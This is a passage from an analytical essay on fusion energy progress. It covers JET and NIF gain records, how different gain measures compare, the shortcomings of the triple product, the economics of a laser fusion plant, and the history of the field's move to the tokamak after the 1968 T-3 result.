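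The fusion energy JET released in a single pulse did rise, to 59 MJ in December 2021 and 69 MJ in October 2023, the second from only 0.2 milligrams of fuel. The scientific gains were 0.33 and 0.37, well below the 1997 figure, but both campaigns aimed to hold plasmas for longer and rehearse how ITER will operate, not to set a gain record. EPFL's *JET Tokamak's Latest Fusion Energy Record* describes the 2023 record shots as a late addition to the campaign. Athina Kappatou, one of the campaign's leaders, told World Nuclear News that the record was "actually a by-product" (*New world record set in JET's final fusion experiments*, 2024).

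The gains are also hard to compare directly. The 1997 figure is a momentary peak, while the later ones are averages over several seconds, which is closer to what a power plant needs. In Weisen's fairer comparison, the 2021 pulses produced about 10 MW for five seconds, 2.5 times the power of the best similar pulse in 1997. According to ITER, the same campaign gave the first direct observation of alpha particles keeping the fuel hot, the process on which the argument for ignition depends.

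Theory also advanced. Physicists have known since 1982 that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat better once the heating power passes a threshold, but they could not reliably predict that threshold. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team in Lausanne has a model that predicts it and agrees with results from existing machines. The model predicts a threshold of at least 43 MW for ITER, which is expected to have 73 MW of heating, and of 26 MW for SPARC, which is expected to have 25 MW. The triple product does not measure this kind of advance, so a flat record understates what the field learned. But the problem took more than forty years to solve, and the predicted threshold leaves SPARC no margin.

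### One shot on four scales

Scientific gain is one of several kinds of gain, and the same shot can score well on one and very badly on another. Fuel gain gives the highest figure because the only input it counts is the heating that the fuel absorbs. Wall-plug gain counts the electricity drawn from the supply, and engineering gain shows whether a plant would have any electricity left to sell.

The table scores JET's 1997 shot on all four, using efficiencies that Wurzel and Hsu consider typical of magnetic machines. These assume that the heating system turns 70 per cent of its electricity into heating power, the fuel absorbs 90 per cent of that, and a steam plant turns 40 per cent of the heat that comes out into electricity.

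| Measure | Definition | JET, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Fusion power ÷ heating power absorbed by the fuel | 0.69 |
| Scientific gain | Fusion power ÷ heating power delivered | 0.62 |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion power ÷ electricity drawn | 0.43 |
| Engineering gain | Electricity left for the grid ÷ electricity fed back into the machine | −0.55 |

JET's 26 MW of heating would take 37 MW of electricity at these efficiencies. Fusion added 16 MW, so 42 MW of heat came out. JET had no steam plant, but one could have made 17 MW of electricity from that heat. The combined power station would have used 20 MW more electricity than it generated, a shortfall of a little over half its consumption. This calculation leaves out the power drawn by JET's magnets, so its true wall-plug gain was lower.

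Engineering gain is η_elec × η_heat × (Q_sci + 1) − 1, where η_elec is the efficiency of the steam plant and η_heat is the efficiency of the heating system. At the efficiencies in the example, a plant breaks even at a scientific gain of about 2.6. With Lawson's one third for the steam plant and a perfect heating system, it breaks even at exactly 2, so Lawson's useful reactor had an engineering gain of zero.

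A commercial fusion plant must produce far more electricity than it uses. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that scientific gain times heating efficiency should be at least 10. A magnetic plant with a conservative heating efficiency of one half would therefore need a scientific gain of 20. A laser plant would need about 100, because lasers waste much more of their electricity. But a machine that recovered 95 per cent of its output as electricity, and fed it back at 90 per cent efficiency, could export power with a scientific gain of only 0.5. Wurzel and Hsu compare reaching a wall-plug gain of 1, which no machine has done, to the Wright brothers' first flight.

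ITER's "less than a factor of ten" therefore refers to the triple product. A working magnetic plant would need about 30 times JET's record scientific gain. Both figures are fair because gain rises so steeply near ignition, but a reader who mistakes the triple-product figure for the gain figure will expect a plant too soon.

### Where the measure misleads

Plasma at half the density gives the same gain if it is confined for twice as long, but temperature can't be traded in this way, and Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to check it whenever someone claims a high triple product. Their example is MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico that crushes magnetised fuel inside a metal cylinder. One of its shots had a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, level with the line for a gain of 1 on their chart. That line assumes a temperature of about 20 keV, but the shot reached only 2.6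 keV. Nuclei fuse a few hundred times more slowly at 2.6 keV than at 15 keV.

Too much heat distorts the measure as well. At 40 keV the formula requires about 2.4 times the triple product that it requires at 15 keV, so very hot plasmas score better than they perform. Three of the best-known D-T shots come out in reverse order:

| Shot | Triple product | Ion temperature | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
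| TFTR, February 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 43 keV | 0.16 |
| TFTR, May 1994 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 44 keV | 0.28 |
| JET, October 1997 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 28 keV | 0.63 |

The shot with the record triple product had about a quarter of the gain of the JET shot. A distortion of this size does little to weaken the case for progress, because the overall rise was 40,000-fold. But small differences near the top of the chart are weak evidence of which machine was closer to a power plant.

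For inertial fusion, the triple product stops being a useful measure once the fuel ignites, because a capsule that heats itself also flies apart sooner. The National Ignition Facility's shot of August 2021, the first in which the burn spread through the fuel, had a slightly lower triple product than a 2017 shot but released about 25 times as much energy. Wurzel and Hsu also changed a convention between their two papers, moving a correction factor from the laser results to the ignition threshold. This tripled almost every laser value on the chart without a new experiment, but the distance to ignition stayed the same.

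Most of this record comes from two people, Hsu and Wurzel, who have a stake in how it looks. Both worked at the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research when they wrote the first paper. By 2025 Hsu was at Lowercarbon Capital, an investment firm, and Wurzel runs a website intended partly for private fusion investors. An early poster, *Progress Toward Fusion Energy Gain as Measured by the Fusion Triple Product*, is described in its subtitle as "an Outreach Tool for Potential Investors". But they publish their data and code, and several of their warnings are inconvenient for anyone raising money. For example, they warn that promoters sometimes inflate the triple product by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time.

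### What the number leaves out

The triple product is a proxy, and it can rise for decades without progress on the requirements it omits, such as breeding tritium, building walls that survive neutrons, and limiting how often a plant must shut for repairs. According to *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy*, on Wurzel's own website, Fusion Energy Base, the National Ignition Facility is close to the triple product that a power plant needs but very far from the necessary efficiency and firing rate. A funder who tracked only the triple product would have thought laser fusion was nearly finished.

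Defenders can answer that no fusion plant was possible without this progress, whatever else a plant requires. In 1969 the best tokamak was five orders of magnitude short of ignition, so even the best tritium-breeding blanket would have had almost no neutrons to absorb. Physicists closed most of that gap in a single generation. Wurzel and Hsu call a high triple product "necessary but not sufficient". If it was necessary, the decades spent raising it were not wasted, though this doesn't show how much work was left.

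## The 2022 ignition result and its distance from a power plant

On 5 December 2022, a shot at the National Ignition Facility released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to its target. No fusion experiment had done that before, and the shot is the best single counterexample to the claim that fusion never reaches its goals. But most of the energy the machine uses never reaches the fuel, so this result alone doesn't show how much closer fusion is to producing electricity.

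### From laser light to burning fuel

Physicists call the facility's method indirect drive, since the laser light never touches the fuel capsule. Abu-Shawareb (2024), in *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*, describes the sequence:

1. **Laser.** The facility's 192 beams deliver 2.05 MJ of ultraviolet light in a pulse lasting billionths of a second.
2. **Can.** The beams enter a can 11 mm tall and 6 mm wide through holes in its ends and strike the inner wall, which is uranium with a gold lining.
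3. **X-rays.** The hot wall fills the can with X-rays at more than three million degrees.
4. **Implosion.** The X-rays blast the outer layer off a diamond capsule 2 mm across, with 0.22 milligrams of frozen D-T fuel coating its inside. The recoil drives the shell inward at nearly 400 km per second and squeezes the frozen fuel to between 1,000 and 2,000 times its starting density.
5. **Hot spot.** The thin fuel vapour at the centre reaches 4 to 6 keV, or roughly 46 to 70 million degrees, and starts to fuse.
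6. **Spreading burn.** Helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the hot spot faster than it loses heat, and the burn spreads into the colder, denser fuel around it. In December 2022 this lasted about 75 trillionths of a second and consumed 4.3 per cent of the fuel before the capsule flew apart.

Compression makes the fuel load small enough to handle. The fraction of the fuel that reacts before it flies apart depends on its density times its radius. At a thousand times the density, a ball of fuel needs only a thousandth of the radius for the same fraction to react. Its mass is proportional to density times radius cubed, so the ball can be a million times lighter. Nuckolls (2007), in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, puts the smallest ball of uncompressed fuel that could ignite at a few grams. Igniting it would take more than a billion joules, and it would explode with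 the force of about 100 tons of TNT.

Compressing cold fuel a thousandfold also takes only a few per cent of the energy needed to heat it to fusion temperatures, according to Nuckolls (1998) in *Early Steps Toward Inertial Fusion Energy (IFE)*. Designers therefore heat a small spot and rely on the burn to heat the rest, which is why Lindl, McCrory and Campbell, in *Progress Toward Ignition and Burn Propagation in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, treat the hot spot as necessary for an efficient target.

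The can makes the squeeze more even because its wall absorbs and re-emits the X-rays many times before they reach the capsule. It also wastes most of the energy. The gains Abu-Shawareb gives imply that the capsule absorbed about 260 kJ of the 2,050 kJ of laser light, and that the fuel received about 18 kJ, less than 1 per cent of the laser energy.

### How much laser energy people thought it would take

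By his own account, Nuckolls used Livermore's weapons codes in the spring of 1960, before anyone had announced a working laser, to calculate the energy needed to implode a milligram of fuel inside a can. He got 3 to 6 million joules, from a source that nobody had yet invented. Livermore's director, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled a starting figure of 1,000 joules.

The 1,000-joule figure dates from about a decade later and applied to direct drive, in which the laser shines on the fuel itself. Keith Brueckner of KMS Fusion had estimated that a 1,000-joule laser could release 1,000 joules of fusion energy. Nuckolls's group got the same answer for a perfectly round implosion with an ideal laser pulse. Around the same time, Nuckolls was telling the government that high-gain indirect drive would need several million joules.

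| When | Basis | Energy delivered | Fusion result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Calculation, indirect drive | 3 to 6 MJ | 50 MJ |
| 1971–72 | Ideal calculation, direct drive | 0.001 MJ | Up to 0.001 MJ |
| 1971–72 | Estimate, indirect drive | Several MJ | High gain |
| Late 1980s | Livermore estimate | 10 MJ | Ignition |
| 1992 | Calculation with improved targets | 1 to 2 MJ | Ignition |
| 2022 | Experiment, indirect drive | 2.05 MJ | 3.1 MJ |

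Nuckolls was a participant and describes himself as an optimist, but he quotes his 1960 memo directly. If he is right, estimates of the energy needed for indirect drive moved up and down around the true figure rather than rising steadily. The predictions of what that energy would achieve were much too optimistic. In the 1960 calculation, 67 per cent of the fuel burned, about fifteen times the share that burned in 2022.

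Nuckolls says that the 1,000-joule figure gave "a strong impetus" to build Shiva, a 10,000-joule laser. In the late 1970s, Shiva's intense light made the plasma inside the can unstable. The instabilities produced fast electrons, which heated the fuel too early and made it harder to compress. Shorter wavelengths reduce this problem, and Shiva's results shaped the next laser, Nova (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2022). By then an expert committee thought that igniting a spreading burn would probably take a laser in the megajoule range.

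Livermore also tested the idea underground, using nuclear explosions to implode small capsules. The laboratory says these tests found no "showstoppers". The detailed results are still classified, so outsiders can't check how strongly they supported building a bigger laser.

### The missed dates

The bigger laser was the National Ignition Facility. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), an audit for Congress, traces its early delays. In 1995 the Department of Energy approved the project at a total cost of about $2.1 billion, with completion due in 2002. Livermore originally expected ignition, meaning a scientific gain above 1, by 2003. By June 2000 the department estimated a cost of $3.3 billion and completion in 2008, and the date for ignition had moved to 2010. The auditors thought $3.9 billion was more accurate, because the department had left out some of the supporting research. They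 blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the department, but they also reported that nobody yet knew how to make lenses that could withstand the beams.

Livermore finished the laser in 2009. According to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010), construction had cost $3.5 billion, an experimental programme would cost another $2 billion, and the deadline for ignition was now September 2012. The goal had grown, without formal approval, from igniting once to igniting repeatedly and reliably. Independent experts consulted for GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* doubted that the first attempt, due in late 2010, would succeed.

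The deadline passed without ignition in either sense. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that the laser exceeded its design specifications, and that theory and computer models had predicted that 1.8 MJ should be enough for ignition. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, Deeney, speaking for the programme, conceded that the schedule was based on the assumption that the codes were a good guide, which they were not.

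In 1997 the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* had warned that existing codes could not handle a full three-dimensional calculation of the target. Codes improved greatly over the next fifteen years, so this may not have been the flaw that mattered in 2012. But several of the faults the team later found were three-dimensional, including the thin membranes that hold the capsule in place, the tube that fills it, pits in its surface and uneven compression.

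Official expectations then fell sharply. Scientific American reported plans to cut ignition research from 80 to 50 per cent of the facility's time. Expert reviewers could not predict whether indirect drive would ever work, according to Nuclear News (2013). According to a later review quoted in Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start*, ignition was unlikely within two years and "uncertain over the next five years", and no known design would guarantee it. Physics Today titled another article *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits*.

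### Two meanings of ignition

The team spent the next decade removing faults one at a time. They replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, put less gas in the can, narrowed the filling tube from 5 to 2 thousandths of a millimetre and shrank the holes through which the beams enter. Scientific gain rose from about 0.015 to 0.03 by 2017 and to 0.09 in early 2021. On 8 August 2021 it jumped to 0.72, when 1.9 MJ of laser light produced 1.3 MJ of fusion energy.

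That shot achieved ignition by the criterion derived from Lawson's work, because fusion heating exceeded all the losses in the hot spot. On one version of the test, in which a score above 1 counts as ignition, the best shots of early 2021 scored about 0.3 and the August shot scored 2.8. The August shot did not meet the definition of ignition that the National Research Council had set for the facility in 1997, which required a scientific gain above 1. Livermore therefore stopped short of declaring ignition, as Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* reports.

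A shot can meet the first standard and miss the second because so little of the laser's energy reaches the fuel. In August 2021 the fuel released about 73 times the energy that the implosion had put into it. That was more than enough for self-heating, but not enough to make up for the energy lost in the can and the capsule.

Repeating the shot was difficult. In five similar attempts, uneven compression and capsule material mixing into the fuel could each cut performance by a factor of roughly two to five. The team then made the capsule about 7 per cent thicker and increased the laser pulse's energy by 8 per cent. The first trial, in September 2022, produced a flattened hot spot and only 1.2 MJ. After the team adjusted the balance between the beams, the December shot released 3.1 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 1.5. It met both standards. World Nuclear News' *US researchers achieve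 historic fusion ignition* uses "ignition" as another name for scientific breakeven.

Gains have since risen further, though unevenly. Two repeats in 2023 had gains of 1.9 and 1.0. *Igniting the future*, from the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, lists yields of 5.2 MJ in February 2024 and 5.0 MJ in February 2025. On 7 April 2025, a retest of the February 2025 design produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) credits a better target and better laser delivery for the improvement, and still gave 8.6 MJ as the record in March 2026.

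The laser could not have repeated that shot at full energy in early 2026. Debris had damaged the final optics, and the facility had temporarily limited the beams to 1.9 MJ (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). The fixes are known and under way, but the optics are still a weak point a quarter of a century after the auditors raised the problem.

### The electricity bill

Abu-Shawareb states that the facility typically uses about 100 times as much energy as the laser delivers, so dividing the scientific gain by 100 gives a rough wall-plug gain.

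| | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser energy | 2.05 MJ | 2.08 MJ |
| Fusion energy | 3.1 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Scientific gain | 1.5 | 4.13 |
| Electricity drawn | About 205 MJ | About 208 MJ |
| Wall-plug gain | About 0.015 | About 0.04 |
| Electricity recoverable at 40 per cent | 1.2 MJ | 3.4 MJ |

The record shot used about 58 kilowatt-hours of electricity. With a steam plant attached, its fusion energy could have generated about one.

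This comparison is somewhat unfair to laser fusion. The designers chose the laser and target to give the best chance of ignition for research, not to save electricity. A plant would use a different laser, so it is fairer to ask how good that laser and its targets would have to be.

### What a laser plant needs

Suppose a laser delivers energy E to each target, turns a share η of its electricity into light, and gets a scientific gain of G. Each shot then draws E/η of electricity and releases G × E of fusion energy. A steam plant that converts 40 per cent of this heat generates 0.4 × G × E. The laser's share of the plant's own output is therefore:

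share = 1/(0.4 × η × G)

If η × G is 2.5, the laser consumes all the electricity the plant generates. At 5 it consumes half, and at 10, the rule of thumb from Wurzel and Hsu, it consumes a quarter, which leaves enough to sell. The 2025 record reaches only about 0.04 when the whole facility's electricity is counted, so η × G would have to rise by a factor of roughly 240 to reach 10. A laser with 10 per cent efficiency would provide a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about 24 would have to come from improving the target to raise the gain from 4 to 100. Nuckolls also gives 100 as the minimum gain for a power plant, with up to 1,000 for an expensive laser.

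A plant also has to fire continually. With a 2 MJ laser, 10 per cent laser efficiency and a gain of 100, each shot would draw 20 MJ of electricity and generate 80 MJ, leaving 60 MJ to sell. At ten shots a second, the plant would deliver 600 MW, the output of a sizeable power station, and use 864,000 targets a day. The National Ignition Facility had fired about one shot a day up to the end of 2012, according to Laser Focus World. Nuckolls says a plant would need billions of explosions over a thirty-year life, which also implies at least a few every second.

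Those targets have to be very cheap. At an assumed price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 MJ of electricity sells for about 83 cents, which must cover the target, the laser and everything else. Nuckolls saw the problem in 1960, when precision capsules looked likely to cost thousands of dollars each, and proposed using plain droplets of liquid fuel from something like an eye-dropper. The targets that work today are still precision-made. The 2022 capsule had a layer of diamond containing tungsten and hung between membranes 45 billionths of a metre thick. Its makers counted 70 pits in its surface, compared with 269 on the capsule of August 2021. Targets also have to perform consistently, since a plant could not sell steady power if identical ones varied twofold in output.

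None of these requirements is new. The expert committee of the late 1970s saw no insurmountable obstacle to laser fusion power. It recommended finding the minimum energy for a spreading burn, understanding how the beams heat the target, developing efficient and cheap lasers, showing that targets could be manufactured commercially, and defining a practical reactor. Experiments have made great progress on the first two. Abu-Shawareb's list of remaining requirements for an energy source includes the laser's energy use, shot rate, target robustness and cost.

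### A goal met for a different customer

Optimists mainly stress that the 2022 result met a hard goal set decades earlier. In 1961 Nuckolls's long-term plan was to scale lasers up from less than a joule to a million joules and to develop high-gain capsules. The 1997 standard of a gain above 1 was public, outsiders could check it, and nobody lowered it when the facility failed to meet it. If Livermore's first target date of 2003 was set when the project was approved in 1995, an expected wait of eight years became 27, an average slip rate of about 0.7. In the mid-2010s officials would no longer commit to reaching the goal, but anyone who concluded then that it was impossible was proved wrong within a decade. This is good evidence that a goal can still be reached after a long delay, at least in plasma physics.

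Critics object that the goal never required a power plant. The facility's primary mission is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions, and in 2000 the Department of Energy planned to devote about 85 per cent of its experiments to weapons physics. Nuckolls acknowledges that his 1960 design released enough energy for weapons work but too little for electricity, that Livermore did not take the idea of generating electricity seriously, and that the weapons programme paid for the research. In May 1992 the Secretary of Energy told him he should be ashamed of proposing the new laser. The department approved the project's first step in January 1993, after Congress voted to suspend nuclear testing.

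A small fusion explosion is useful to a weapons laboratory however much electricity it takes to produce, so a standard that ignores that electricity suits the laboratory well. The facility spent more than a decade failing to meet the standard, so it doesn't follow that anyone chose an easy target to impress the public. But the critics are right that a gain above 1, though a demanding test of whether a capsule could be made to burn, showed almost nothing about whether a laser fusion plant could produce more electricity than it used.

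Military funding probably also explains why the work continued after 2012. An energy agency with a missed deadline, unreliable codes and no forecast of success would have had little reason to keep a $3.5 billion laser running for ten more years. The weapons programme had other uses for the laser, and Brunton reports that the facility recently used the output of an ignition shot to help certify that the W87-1 warhead can survive hostile conditions.

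NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, approved the next upgrade in April 2026, also to support the stockpile (NNSA, 2026). Brunton expects the upgraded facility to begin operating in 2032, if funding continues, with 2.6 MJ of laser energy and more than 30 MJ of fusion energy per shot, a scientific gain of about 12. If the facility still drew 100 times the laser's energy, its wall-plug gain would be about 0.12.

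## The 1968 T-3 result and the choice of the tokamak

Most magnetic fusion laboratories settled on one kind of machine, the tokamak, within a few years of a single Soviet result in 1968. Some critics blame fusion's delay on that commitment. Whether they are right depends on what the alternatives were, how good the Soviet evidence was, and what the laboratories gave up.

### The machines of the 1960s

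A pinch, such as Britain's ZETA, squeezes the plasma with the magnetic field of a current running through it. In theory the temperature rises with the square of the current, so pinches looked like a quick route to a reactor. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) recalls that the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow put most of its early effort into them. One pinch gave off neutrons in July 1952, but the column of plasma was unstable and more current did not make it hotter.

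A mirror machine is a straight tube with a stronger magnetic field at each end. Charged particles spiral along the field, and the stronger field turns them back unless they are moving nearly straight along the tube. If the field at the ends is four times as strong as in the middle, particles moving within 30 degrees of the field's direction escape. Collisions keep knocking other particles into that range, so the ends always leak. Livermore chose this approach in the 1950s.

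Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends, but the field is then stronger on the inside of the bend, which makes nuclei and electrons drift apart and pushes the plasma into the wall. Twisting the field lines cancels these drifts. A stellarator gets the twist from its coils or the shape of its tube, and a tokamak gets it from the current in its plasma. Lyman Spitzer, who invented the stellarator at Princeton, also worked out the tokamak arrangement in January 1952 and rejected it in the same paragraph. *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* (Stix, 1998) quotes his two reasons, which were that nobody could sustain such a current in a steady state and that creating it quickly would probably make the plasma oscillate.

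Princeton's stellarators lost plasma far faster than simple theory predicted. In that theory a particle moves sideways only when it collides with another, and then only by about the radius of its spiral, roughly a centimetre for a deuterium nucleus in a reactor. Hot particles collide less often, so heating should improve confinement, and doubling the field should make the plasma last four times as long. The stellarators instead followed a rule named after the physicist David Bohm. For a machine of a given size:

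confinement time ∝ magnetic field ÷ electron temperature

Under this rule, heating a plasma from one million to 100 million degrees cuts its confinement time a hundredfold. The B-3, an early Princeton machine, lost plasma about three times faster than the rule predicts and never held it for more than a few tens of microseconds. Losses in the much larger Model C, which started in 1961, also followed the rule. Its team suspected flaws in the magnetic field, but measurements with an electron beam ruled them out as the cause.

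### The claim and the doubts

Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, reported at a conference in Britain in 1965 that tokamaks were confining plasma for almost ten times as long as Bohm's rule allowed. Spitzer, who summed up the experiments, answered that this did not yet disprove the rule.

Artsimovich presented stronger results in August 1968 at a conference in Novosibirsk, Siberia. According to ITER's *August 1968*, he announced that two tokamaks, T-3 and TM-3, had heated electrons to more than ten million degrees and held the plasma for 10 to 20 milliseconds. ITER says Princeton's stellarator had never passed one million degrees or one millisecond. That comparison is a little unfair to Princeton, since Stix reports that by 1969 radio-wave heating had brought the nuclei in Model C to an average of 400 eV, or more than four million degrees.

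Mel Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that the result was impossible and that he must have measured runaway electrons. The electric field that drives a tokamak's current also accelerates individual electrons. Fast electrons collide less often than slow ones, so a few keep gaining speed. The Soviet figure was an average over the plasma, so a small number of very energetic electrons could have inflated it.

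Other physicists questioned the temperature of the nuclei, which the Soviet team had inferred from atoms escaping the plasma. In *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research* (1969), Tuck reports that the team then checked the temperature by counting neutrons, and that both methods gave about five million degrees. But neutrons had misled the ZETA team ten years earlier, so Western physicists had good reason to want a different kind of evidence.

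### The measurement in Moscow

Artsimovich invited Culham, the British fusion laboratory, to measure the temperature with its own instruments. Four scientists and a technician took five tonnes of equipment to the Kurchatov Institute in the spring of 1969.

Their method, called Thomson scattering, sends a short pulse of laser light into the plasma, where electrons scatter a tiny part of it sideways. Electrons moving towards the detector shorten the wavelength of the light they scatter, and those moving away lengthen it. The laser emits almost a single wavelength, so the spread of wavelengths in the scattered light gives the spread of electron speeds, and therefore the temperature. The brightness of the scattered light gives the density. Hughes (1962) had proposed the idea in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*, two years after the first laser. In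 1964, a Culham group that included Mike Forrest, one of the Moscow team, published an observation of the effect.

For light scattered at right angles, the spread on either side of the laser's wavelength λ, measured to the point where the brightness has fallen to 37 per cent of its peak, is

Δλ = 2λ√(T/511 keV)

where T is the electron temperature and 511 keV is the energy equivalent of an electron's mass. A ruby laser emits at 694 nanometres, so the spread is about 19 nanometres at 100 eV and 61 at 1 keV. Runaway electrons could not fake this. A few of them would add a faint trace of light far from the laser's wavelength but would hardly change the width of the main peak.

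The measurement was difficult because plasma at T-3's density scatters very little light, at most about one photon in fifty billion per centimetre. The team had to open the machine to fit windows, and to keep a laser aligned in a basement where the generators made the floor vibrate like "the skin of a drum", as Forrest recalls in ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*. The breakthrough came on 22 July 1969, when Derek Robinson noted an electron temperature of 1 keV. By early August the team had fired the laser into 88 plasma shots, and ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* puts most of the temperatures at around ten million degrees.

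*Nature* published the results that November. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (Peacock, Robinson and colleagues, 1969) reports temperatures from 100 eV to 1 keV, or 1.2 to 11.6 million degrees, at densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ per cubic centimetre. These measurements agreed with those from other methods wherever the team could compare them directly.

This settled the argument about the electrons, but the tokamak did not lead on every measure. Tuck's article compares it with Scylla IV, a theta pinch at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Coils around Scylla IV's straight tube compressed a dense plasma for a few millionths of a second.

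| | Tokamak | Scylla IV | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion temperature (keV) | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Density (per cm³) | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Confinement time (s) | 0.02 | 0.000005 | – |
| Density × time (s per cm³) | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ |

The tokamak's product of density and confinement time is five times Scylla IV's, but Scylla IV's triple product, which also includes temperature, is twice the tokamak's. Tuck had founded the Los Alamos programme and had an interest in the comparison, but the table, if anything, overstates the tokamak's performance. Its figures imply a triple product 25 times the one Wurzel and Hsu later assigned to T-3.

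Artsimovich thought ring-shaped machines were the most promising, but he did not want everyone to build tokamaks. He called for "peaceful coexistence" between approaches and put the theta pinch first on a list of priorities for the United States. Before the Culham team had its result, he said he would advise American officials to wait one or two years until the interpretation of the tokamak data was certain.

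### The convergence

Princeton decided to convert Model C into a tokamak as soon as the Culham result came in. By ITER's account, the converted machine had matched T-3's results six months after that decision. The title of a 1971 paper listed by Fusion Energy Base gives the time from proposal to first plasma as eight months, which doesn't quite fit ITER's account. Either way, a rival laboratory had reproduced the result on its own hardware within about a year, and that is stronger evidence than the Moscow measurement alone.

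From 1970, according to Shafranov and colleagues, several American and European laboratories began closing their other lines of research. France had a large tokamak by 1973, and Moscow and Princeton each started another in 1975. Artsimovich had said in 1969 that the plasma current could not heat a tokamak beyond several keV, and had suggested injecting fast neutral atoms. Princeton's new machine, the PLT, used this method and reached about 8 keV in 1978. *History of Fusion* (Chuyanov, 2009) lists further tokamaks in San Diego (1978) and Garching (1980), followed by three very large ones, TFTR, JET and JT-60, between 1982 and 1985.

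Mirror machines lasted longer than most of the alternatives. In 1977 Livermore began building the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, and later enlarged the design into MFTF-B, with a vacuum vessel 58 metres long and the largest set of superconducting magnets in the world. Karpenko (1985), in *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)*, described it as more than a tenfold step up from earlier mirror experiments and expected it to begin operating in 1988. The government shut it down on 21 February 1986, the day Livermore dedicated it (Beautiful Public Data, *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*), and nobody ever ran a fusion experiment on it.

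Sources differ on the reason and the cost. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* says that the Department of Energy gave it up in favour of more promising tokamak designs, and puts its cost at $246 million. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* gives a cost of $372 million and attributes the decision to shrinking budgets and fading interest in new energy sources after the 1970s energy crisis. The two explanations are compatible, since a government with less to spend had to drop something and kept the approach with the better results.

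### What concentration bought

Because dozens of laboratories built tokamaks of different sizes, physicists could pool the results and fit a formula for confinement time, which they could not have done with one tokamak, one mirror and one pinch. In the version that ITER's designers used, confinement time grows nearly in proportion to the plasma current and nearly with the square of the machine's radius. It also varies with heating power to the exponent −0.69, so doubling the heating shortens confinement by 38 per cent and the plasma holds only 24 per cent more heat. Advances also spread quickly. When the Garching team found in 1982 that a tokamak plasma could suddenly start holding its heat better, other teams had machines on which to try it.

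The 40,000-fold rise in the triple product between T-3 and TFTR is the main evidence that the tokamak was the right choice. Tokamaks also received most of the money and staff after 1970, however, so the rise is not independent evidence. T-3's lead in 1969 is harder to attribute to greater resources, because the Princeton stellarator programme it outperformed was one of the two largest in American fusion.

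Later American stellarators did not improve the case for pursuing several reactor designs. A 2008 letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly calls their results "at best lackluster". The writer clearly favours tokamaks, but the government had already cancelled a new stellarator at Princeton, and the machine's complexity was one of the letter's main complaints.

### What it may have cost

Spitzer's two objections of 1952 still apply. A transformer can drive a tokamak's current only in pulses, so a plant that ran continuously would need another way to sustain the current. The current can also collapse. In a disruption, the plasma cools suddenly and its electrical resistance jumps. The falling current then creates a strong electric field, which can accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light. In a lecture reported by Bwog, a student news site at Columbia University, the physicist Allen Boozer described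 the danger of such electrons striking the wall. Gottlieb suspected these runaway electrons of spoiling T-3's data, and they have since become a design problem for large tokamaks.

Another drawback of the tokamak is its size. Chuyanov, who worked at the Kurchatov Institute in the 1960s and later at ITER, accepts that better confinement requires big, expensive machines, and that there is "no hope to build small cheap model of a fusion reactor". He proposes that countries share the expense. Fumento reports that Robert Hirsch, who ran the American programme when it chose to build TFTR, predicted in 2015 that tokamak power would "almost certainly be a commercial failure", though he thought researchers working on other approaches could learn from it.

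Tokamak researchers reply that they are making progress in controlling the instabilities. World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026) reports that MAST Upgrade, a compact British tokamak, has reached its highest plasma pressure yet while overcoming some of these instabilities. This is a record for one machine and falls well short of showing that a power plant could avoid disruptions for months at a time.

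The best evidence that the field dismissed an alternative too soon comes from Wendelstein 7-X, a large stellarator in Greifswald, Germany. In February 2023 its team held a plasma for more than eight minutes, and they aim to reach thirty. On 22 May 2025 they sustained a record triple product for 43 seconds, higher than any tokamak had reached over a long pulse, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research*.

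The institute, which operates the machine, has also described the value as on a par with the best tokamak experiments. However, tokamaks still hold the record for short pulses, according to World Nuclear News' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new fusion performance records*. Wendelstein 7-X also has an advantage in the long-pulse comparison that is unrelated to confinement. The stellarator's magnets are superconducting, while JET and JT-60U had copper magnets, which overheat if they run for long.

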